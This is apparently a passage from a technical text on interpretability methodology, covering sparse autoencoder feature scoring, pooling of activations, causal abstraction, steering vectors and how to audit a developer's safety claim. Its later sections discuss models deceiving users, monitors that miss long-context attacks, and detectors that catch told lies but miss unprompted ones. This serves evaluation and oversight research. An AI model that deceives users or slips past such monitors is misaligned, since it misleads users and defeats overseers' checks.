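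For each dictionary, Llama-3.1-70B explained and scored 100 randomly chosen features. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped at every layer tested, while the control scored close to chance. The average score therefore reflected whether words had consistent vectors, but hardly depended on whether the model had been trained.

The scores did separate trained from randomised models at the smallest size. Heap and colleagues report that randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and that the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also cite earlier work on one-layer transformers where the scores clearly distinguished trained from random models. But the difference at 70 million parameters may be modest, because their appendix describes the detailed curves for that size as similar.

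The gap may have narrowed because larger models had larger dictionaries, with 64 features per dimension of the residual stream. Heap and colleagues speculate that features in a larger dictionary are more specific and therefore easier to recognise from a description. That would make the test easier and leave less room for a gap.

The average does not show that many features in the randomised models fired on a single word or piece of a word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest". These features are easy to explain and recognise, so they can score well. A network with random weights still carries information about which words are in its input, as in the experiment with film reviews and a random BERT.

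Heap and colleagues measured how abstract a feature is by the entropy of its activation over token types. The entropy is zero for a feature that fires only on "papers" and higher for one that divides its activation among many words. In the trained model, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

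High entropy alone is not a sign of learning. It was consistently high in the control, whose features fired on many unrelated tokens and had poor explanations. The clearest separation came from plotting each feature's entropy against its explanation score in Pythia-6.9B:

| | Features that respond to few token types | Features that respond to many token types |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Explanations score well | Some explanations score well |
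| Randomised models | Explanations score well | Explanations tend to score badly |
| Control | Rare | Explanations score badly |

Features that responded to many different words and still had a good explanation were characteristic of the trained model. Averaging the explanation scores mixes these features with those that responded to a single word, and averaging the entropies hides which features had good explanations. Detecting these features requires looking at each feature's explanation score and entropy together.

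Heap and colleagues calculated entropy from each feature's strongest examples, so the measure leaves out weak firings. It also counts different spellings as different types, so a feature that fires equally on "Paper", "paper", "papers" and "Papers" has 2 bits of entropy without being any more abstract. They call the measure a proof of concept, and they tested only the Pythia family. Their result shows that a high average score is not enough to establish that features reflect learning, but it does not show that features from trained models are meaningless.

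### Comparing dictionaries and ranking features

Even between trained models, a difference in average scores may come from how researchers ran the test. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and their wording. They compared the effects of these changes with the effects of switching between three dictionary designs, on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

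The choice of example texts had the largest effect on the simulation score. For each feature, the researchers made five draws of 10 texts from the 100 that activated it most strongly. They report in the text that the draw explained 59% of the variance for Pythia and the design explained under 7%, but their detailed table gives 50% and 2%.

Averages over all the features show where this variance came from:

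| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

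Mean detection scores were stable in most conditions, as Van der Ben and colleagues report, but the mean simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. It also rose and fell in almost the same way in both models, as did purity. Sampling error can't easily explain this, because independent errors would mostly cancel in averages over more than 150 features, and the two models have entirely different features. Something common to all the features in a draw probably shifted their scores together. It could have been a random seed that selected the same ranks from every feature's list or put the texts in the same order.

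The variance figures measure this kind of shift, because the paper's statistical model gives each draw one effect that applies to every feature. They are a good reason to test two dictionaries on the same draw, which would cancel a shared shift. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking of features, so the figures are not evidence that the ranking is unstable.

A separate comparison of the highest-scoring features in each draw shows how consistent the rankings were. For simulation on Pythia, the top 10 from two draws shared fewer than one feature on average, and the top 20 shared two or three. With around 240 features, chance would give about 0.4 and 1.7. Detection was only slightly more consistent, despite its stable average. Fuzzing was the most consistent across draws, with two or three shared features in the top 10, but it was unreliable in most other comparisons.

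Although the average detection score was stable, a small change in the answers was enough to move a feature in or out of the top 10. With 10 texts of each kind and yes-or-no answers, a feature's score can change only in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation across features was also about 0.05, so most features were within a step or two of each other, and many must have tied.

One Pythia feature got nearly identical explanations in all five draws, each about algebraic equations and variables, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. When the researchers reworded explanations and scored them on the same texts, about seven of the top 10 features stayed in the top 10 for simulation and nine for detection. The explanations themselves were not the main problem, so checking whether two explanations agree does not replace scoring them on several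 sets of texts.

Changing the collection of texts also changed the rankings, but this is harder to interpret because a feature that scores well on ordinary prose and badly on computer code might be specialised. The rankings by simulation score also differed between the Pile and C4, where specialisation is a less likely explanation because both are general web text.

The ranking of the three designs depended on the model. The Matryoshka dictionary had the lowest average simulation score on Pythia (0.60) and the highest on Apertus (0.68). The averages also depend on which features are included. Requiring 10 activating examples instead of one removed about half of the Apertus features.

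Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the explainer model, the source of the texts, the number of draws, and how many examples the explainer saw and how the researchers chose them. They also recommend repeating the test and reporting how far the top-ranked features overlap. This matters most when someone picks a few high-scoring features for closer study, because a different draw might well have produced a different list.

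### From tokens to documents

Many uses of features need one value for a whole document. The pooling rules are the same as for probes, with one addition: because most SAE activations are exactly zero, a researcher can also ask whether the feature fired at all. The bridge feature shows how the rules differ:

| Document | Any firing | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong firing in 100 tokens | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
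| Ten weak firings in 100 tokens | Yes | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| One strong firing in 1,000 tokens | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |

The strong firing has a 95% chance of being about bridges, and each weak one has a 10% chance. Only the maximum separates the first two documents. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) likewise notes that the mean cannot distinguish a steady, moderate activation from an occasional spike.

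A feature is more likely to fire at least once in a longer text, just as a probe's false alarms accumulate in long texts. Features in the Apertus dictionary fire on an average of 0.24% of tokens. If a feature fired at that rate independently on each token, it would fire at least once in 22% of 100-token texts and 91% of 1,000-token texts.

Answer length could affect the method Carlson proposes for economists. The method turns each answer to an open-ended survey question into thousands of yes-or-no concept indicators by pooling the activations and checking whether the result is above zero. It then tests each indicator for a difference between groups. If one group writes longer answers, many concepts will seem more common in that group. Comparing answers of similar length would help, but correcting for the number of tests would not, because the difference is not due to chance.

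A yes-or-no value can still work well for classifying texts. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used features from Gemma 2 models to detect toxic language, harmful prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They added up each feature's activations over the text, then either kept the sum or recorded only whether it was above 1. A simple classifier trained on the yes-or-no values did better than one trained on word counts and one trained on the model's activations at the last token. Keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token sometimes did slightly better but took more computation.

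These results don't show that each yes-or-no value accurately indicates its concept, because a classifier with thousands of features can give little weight to the noisy ones and combine the rest. Someone who reads a single value as "this text mentions bridges" can't use other features to offset its errors. Gallifant and colleagues also did not compare their rules with the maximum or the mean over a document.

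For document search, summing a feature's activations seems to work better than taking their maximum. *Latent Terms* (2026) found that the maximum gave consistently but slightly worse results. Its explanation is that the maximum discards useful evidence from repeated weak activations. *CASPER* (2025), a search model for scientific papers that does not use an SAE, takes the maximum for individual words but the sum for research concepts, because repeated mentions of a concept often indicate that a paper is relevant to it.

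A researcher who doesn't know whether the evidence will be brief or spread out can keep more than one summary value. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses SAE features to select training data, records the mean and the maximum for each problem and separately for its solution. It also records their lengths so that later steps can take length into account.

The best pooling rule can also depend on whether pooling comes before or after the features are computed. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled raw activations to detect false statements, the maximum did worse than the mean in 9 of 12 settings. When a small network first turned each token's activations into learned features, the maximum did better in all 12. SAE features are also computed one token at a time, so they may suit the maximum better than raw activations do. However, Fujikawa and Sato trained their features for the task, whereas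 an SAE learns its features without labels.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the activations over a stretch of text before passing them to the dictionary, instead of encoding each token and then averaging. The two orders give different results because the usual SAE encoder sets negative values to zero. Suppose a feature's value before this cutoff is 5 at one token and −1 at nine others. Encoding each token first gives an average of 0.5, but averaging first gives −0.4, which the encoder turns into 0. With a fixed encoder of this kind, averaging first never gives a higher value. *Beyond Token Scale* trains its dictionary on the averages, so the encoder can adapt to them, but a concept that appears at only one token in a long passage still contributes little to the average.

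## Checking a summary against the safety claim it supports

Whether a researcher should take the mean or the maximum of activations depends on how the model uses them, which the researcher can't determine from the activations alone.

Suppose a model has two internal values and refuses a request whenever either value is above 3. It refuses at (4, 0) but not at (2, 2). Both states have a mean of 2, but their maximums differ, at 4 and 2. Now suppose the model refuses when the sum is above 6 instead. It refuses at (4, 4) but not at (4, 0). Both of these states have a maximum of 4, so the maximum can't distinguish them, but the mean can, because it is 4 for the first and 2 for the second.

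| Internal values | Mean | Maximum | Refuses if any value is above 3 | Refuses if the sum is above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2 | 4 | Yes | No |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The mean works for the second rule only because there are always two values. If texts varied in length, the researcher would need the sum itself, because (2, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same mean but only the second has a sum above 6.

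### Same summary, same effect

Let $V$ be a set of internal values, $\sigma$ a summary of them, and $y_{V \leftarrow v}(x)$ the model's behaviour on input $x$ after someone sets $V$ to $v$. The summary keeps the causal facts about $V$ if, for every input and every pair of states $v$ and $v'$,

$$\sigma(v) = \sigma(v') \;\Rightarrow\; y_{V \leftarrow v}(x) = y_{V \leftarrow v'}(x)$$

Any two states with the same summary must lead to the same behaviour when a researcher puts them into the model. A correlation between states and behaviour isn't enough.

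The condition allows states with different summaries to lead to the same behaviour, so a summary that keeps every value always passes. The aim is to find one that passes with far fewer numbers.

To test a summary, a researcher can collect states from many prompts, find pairs with nearly the same summary value, and patch the two members of each pair separately into the same prompt. If even one pair produces clearly different behaviour, the condition fails. If the behaviour matches within every pair tested, that is weaker evidence that the condition holds, because nobody can try every state.

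### Total cholesterol

The standard example of a summary that fails comes from medicine. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), imagine a population in which one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it. The researchers in the example don't know that there are two kinds, so they measure only the total. The risk actually depends on both:

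| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A diet that brings someone's total cholesterol to medium could leave them with a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol it changes. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. A randomised trial would measure only the effect of the diet the researchers chose, so it would not reveal that another diet could do the opposite. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute contradictory findings about total cholesterol in real diet experiments to this ambiguity.

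Observing the population gives a third answer. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. The risk among people with a medium total is therefore

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.10 + 0.32 \times 0.80}{0.12 + 0.32} = 0.61$$

The 61% risk is an average over two groups, and no one in the population has that risk. The average would change if the relative sizes of the groups changed.

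Spirtes and Scheines also describe a case where total cholesterol is enough to determine the risk of heart disease. If that risk is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, however the total is made up, then any diet that produces a medium total leads to the same risk. But in their example HDL also causes a second disease, with a risk of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high, and the total doesn't determine that risk. A summary can therefore be adequate for one outcome but not for another. An average that predicts whether a model refuses may be a poor guide to whether its answers are true.

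Changing the mean of some activations is ambiguous in the same way. Adding (1, 1), (2, 0) or (102, −100) to a pair of activations raises their mean by 1. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that an intervention on an average is therefore not well defined. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out a second ambiguity: the intervention could cut the components off from their usual causes, or it could fix only their total and let them keep responding to those causes. In a language model, a researcher could freeze each head in a group at a chosen output, or hold the sum of their outputs constant while each head still responds to the text.

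### How an intervention can create confounding

Confounding normally means that a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its effect, so their correlation differs from the causal effect. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) show in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that when variables are aggregated, whether their relationship is confounded can depend on how someone carries out the intervention.

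In their example, two identical shops sell two products and want to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold. Suppose the products cost 1 and 10, and their sales vary independently and by the same amount. Shop A changes its total while keeping the mix of products that usually goes with that total. Its revenue rises by 5.5 per extra item, as one would predict from past records. Shop B keeps sales of the cheap product fixed and advertises the expensive one until it reaches its target total, so its revenue rises by 10 per extra item. Shop A would conclude that the records show the true effect, while shop B would conclude that they are confounded.

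Zhu and colleagues call shop A's method a natural intervention because it draws the detailed state from the states that normally occur with the chosen total. If nothing confounds the detailed variables, a natural intervention gives the same result as observation.

The equivalent for a language model is to patch in activations from a real prompt that has the desired average. Adding a constant to every activation could put the model in a state that no text produces. But the result of a natural intervention depends on the prompts it draws from. In the cholesterol example, a natural intervention would give the 61% risk, but a different risk in a population with different diets.

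### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction extends the condition from single summaries to whole simplified models. Suppose that $L$ is a detailed model, $H$ is a simple one, and $\omega(i)$ is the simple version of an intervention $i$. Rubenstein and colleagues call the simple model an exact transformation if

$$\sigma\big(\text{result of } i \text{ in } L\big) = \text{result of } \omega(i) \text{ in } H$$

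for every allowed intervention. Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the simple model. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) explains that merging variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to neural networks. One example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for this task checks each pair, records only "same" or "different", and compares the two results.

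Suppose the input is two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". A researcher replaces the activations that represent the second pair's result with those from a run in which the second pair was two triangles. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change to "true". Activations from a run with two pentagons should have the same effect, because the algorithm stores only whether the shapes match. Geiger and colleagues call this patching an interchange intervention. They measure how well the algorithm describes the network by the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

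They also show that any simplification of this kind consists of three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. Merging variables loses no information by itself. For example, HDL and LDL can become one variable, "cholesterol", whose value is a pair of numbers. Merging values then loses information, because (high, low) and (low, high) both become "medium". Averaging attention heads merges both variables and values in one step.

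*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) uses this distinction to defend testing total cholesterol when the only question is whether some kind of cholesterol affects heart disease, as long as researchers state their conclusion about the pair. Similarly, an average over a layer could support the claim that something in the layer affects refusals, but not the claim that raising the average would cause more refusals.

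The paper also objects that requiring agreement under intervention is excessive in sciences where nobody can intervene. This objection is weak for language models. As Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and change every value in a neural network exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies.

### When the condition holds only approximately

A more serious objection is that exact conditions rarely hold. Zhu and colleagues call them stringent, and two sets of activations with the same average will almost never give identical outputs. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that scientific models such as the ideal gas law are generally approximate, and that the useful question is how large the error is. They propose measuring the worst error, the expected error or the probability of a serious error.

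These measures can rank two summaries differently. Suppose a researcher uses each summary to predict the chance of refusal after each of 1,000 interventions. Summary A is exactly right 990 times and completely wrong 10 times, while Summary B is always off by one percentage point.

| Measure of error | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst | 1 | 0.01 |
| Share of errors of at least 0.5 | 1% | 0% |

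Both summaries have the same average error, but summary A is no use for a safety claim if the 10 failures are the dangerous requests. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction lets the researcher choose which statistic to report. Their accuracy for interchange interventions is an average, so it could be 99% even if the failures are the dangerous requests.

The researcher also has to decide which interventions to count. Beckers and colleagues argue that the purpose of an abstraction is often to leave out rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't worry about reaching that average by making one corner extremely hot and freezing the rest. They therefore weight each detailed intervention by how likely it is. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) similarly has researchers state how they would carry out an intervention. If doctors use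 only a few diets with similar effects on HDL and LDL, total cholesterol becomes a better summary.

Zhu and colleagues doubt that researchers can agree on the weights when there are so many possible interventions. Safety claims face a further difficulty because an attacker may look for a severe failure that the average hides. Likely cases can reasonably support claims about ordinary use, but claims about attacks need the worst case that a determined search can find.

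### Choosing a summary for each claim

Four kinds of safety claim need different evidence:

| Claim | Summary that fits | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is rare | Share of a representative sample that shows it, with a margin of error | Reporting the average of an internal score |
| The behaviour never occurs | Number of independent tests, number of cases found, and the highest rate they allow | Treating zero cases as a rate of zero |
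| One component produces the behaviour | Effect of removing and inserting it on each input | Reporting only the average effect |
| A monitor would catch the behaviour | Share caught at a fixed false alarm rate | Reporting only the AUROC |

For the first claim, it matters whether conversations are classified before or after the scores are averaged. An average deception score of 0.02 could mean that every conversation scored 0.02, or that 2% scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Classifying each conversation first and then averaging gives the share of conversations that show deception. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations show it, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points.

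If a component produces a behaviour, removing the component should stop the behaviour, and inserting its activations into another prompt should cause it. Self-repair can preserve the behaviour even when the removed component matters, so the researcher should also remove likely backups. If different groups of examples use different components, supporting the claim requires a separate result for each group.

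A monitor can use a signal that doesn't cause the behaviour, but it has to work in the conditions where people will use it. Those conditions include text length, since probes that worked on short texts missed nearly every attack in very long ones.

### When tests find no cases

The calculation that set the minimum number of harmless texts for a monitor's threshold also limits how common an unseen behaviour can be. If the behaviour has probability $p$ on each input, $n$ independent tests will find no cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that probability 5%:

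$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 tests find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a service that handles 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean 100,000 cases a day. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests, again with no cases.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If someone writes 300 prompts by making small changes to 10 templates, and all prompts from the same template give the same result, there are effectively only 10 tests and the limit is 26%. The calculation also assumes that the researcher would recognise every case. If the detection method finds only half of them, the limit for 300 independent tests doubles from 1% to 2%.

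The most important assumption is that the test inputs come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Suppose that a share $q$ of real requests are of a kind that the tests left out, such as very long conversations. The tests provide no limit for those requests, so the rate in deployment could be as high as

$$(1-q)\frac{3}{n} + q$$

With 300 tests and $q$ at 2%, this is about 3%. More tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 2%, so the researcher also has to sample the missing requests.

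Attackers choose their inputs, so a rate measured on random prompts does not apply to them. Finding no cases in 3,000 tests is consistent with a true rate of 0.1%. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from each failure could do better. A claim that a behaviour never occurs under attack therefore depends on how hard the testers searched for it, and the number of random prompts is a poor measure of that.

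### Steering effects that go both ways

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual way to make one is to take $N$ pairs of texts, where one text in each pair shows the behaviour and the other doesn't, and average the differences in their activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

Earlier studies mostly reported the vector's average effect as well, which can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite effect.

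Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that such reversals are common. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, with most of the results from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. In some datasets, the slopes formed two separate clusters, so the average slope described neither cluster.

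Part of the variation came from the format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B, but some vectors still worked much better when that answer was A, and others when it was B. Balancing the letters keeps this bias out of the average but doesn't remove it from individual questions.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) investigated the cause using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 such datasets. For each pair of texts, Braun measured the cosine similarity between the pair's difference in activations and the averaged vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Datasets with higher similarities had larger steering effects and fewer reversed questions. In the least steerable datasets, many differences were scattered or nearly at right angles to the vector.

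The average can mislead by pointing in a direction that no pair has. If half of the pairs differ by (1, 1) and half by (1, −1), the steering vector is (1, 0), and each pair's difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to it. Low similarities are a warning sign that researchers can check for before they run any steering experiments.

Collecting more pairs makes the vector more stable but doesn't make the pairs more consistent with each other. In most of Braun's datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to one from 500 pairs, though the 150 were among the 500, which raises the figure somewhat. The vectors converged faster on the more steerable datasets, but a precisely estimated vector can still have the wrong effect on many inputs.

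*IDEEA* (2026) calls using one direction for every input a central limitation of standard steering and proposes choosing the direction to suit the input. The standard method it describes steers only the attention heads whose probes are most accurate. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions in attention heads that detect a concept but make the model express it less when added. A head with such a direction could easily rank among the most accurate, so the standard method risks selecting heads that steer the model the wrong way.

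Researchers also need to compare a steering effect with the effects of other directions of the same size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model carry out a particular task. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54, but three comparison directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scored only 0.18 in Qwen, so a researcher who used it as the only control would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the task.

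### Auditing a claim

Suppose that a developer's safety report states that an SAE feature for deception fired on only 0.1% of tokens in 10,000 test conversations, and concludes that the model rarely deceives users. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens, the feature fired 10,000 times in total. An outside researcher with access to the model could check the claim in five steps:

1. State the intervention. If the feature helps to cause deception, setting it to zero should make some deceptive replies honest. The developer's conclusion also assumes that the model can't deceive users without the feature firing, which needs separate evidence.
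2. Split the data. The 10,000 firings could be one in every conversation or a firing on every token of just 10 conversations. Count them by conversation, then by task, length and type of token.
3. Change the operator. Rank the conversations by their highest activation as well as their average, and read the ones at the top. If the conclusion depends on the operator, find out which one matches how the model uses the feature.
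4. Plant a known case. Replace 50 conversations in which the feature never fired with 50 in which the model is known to lie, and recalculate the summary. If the feature fires on 20 tokens in each, the overall share rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%.
5. Intervene on what the summary names. Set the feature to zero in the planted conversations and raise it in honest ones. Compare the results with equally large changes to related features as well as random directions.

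The fourth step is often the quickest way to find a problem. Here it shows that the developer's figure would hardly change if the model lied in 50 more conversations, so the figure can't support a claim that lying is rare. Counting the conversations in which the feature fires strongly might work better. If the feature doesn't fire in the planted conversations, its low average isn't evidence of how often the model lies. The planted lies should also resemble the ones that matter, because a detector can recognise lies a model was told to tell and miss those it tells unprompted.

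An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker shows how much these steps can add to a real result. They steered three models towards "unknown" to test whether the models would say "I don't know" instead of giving wrong answers to 4,000 factual questions. They specified the intervention precisely, using a steering strength that had a fixed side effect on unrelated text.

They also split the errors by how often the model repeated its answer. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and five random samples. If all six answers were wrong, they called the error confident when at least four of the samples matched the most likely answer and uncertain when at most two did. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones.

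A single average would depend on the mix of cases, as in the comparisons of layers. It would also hide that steering has little effect on the confident errors, which are probably the most likely to mislead a user.

A model that says "I don't know" more often may also say it to questions it would have answered correctly. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tried steering models only on questions that a probe had flagged. Compared with steering on every question, this had to keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and cause at most half as many refusals on questions the model had got right. Only Qwen met both requirements.

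They compared each direction with a random one that had the same side effect. Given the results for task vectors in Qwen, directions for related concepts would be a stricter control. They could also easily add a planted case by asking about people who don't exist, since "I don't know" is then a suitable answer and any confident biography is an error.
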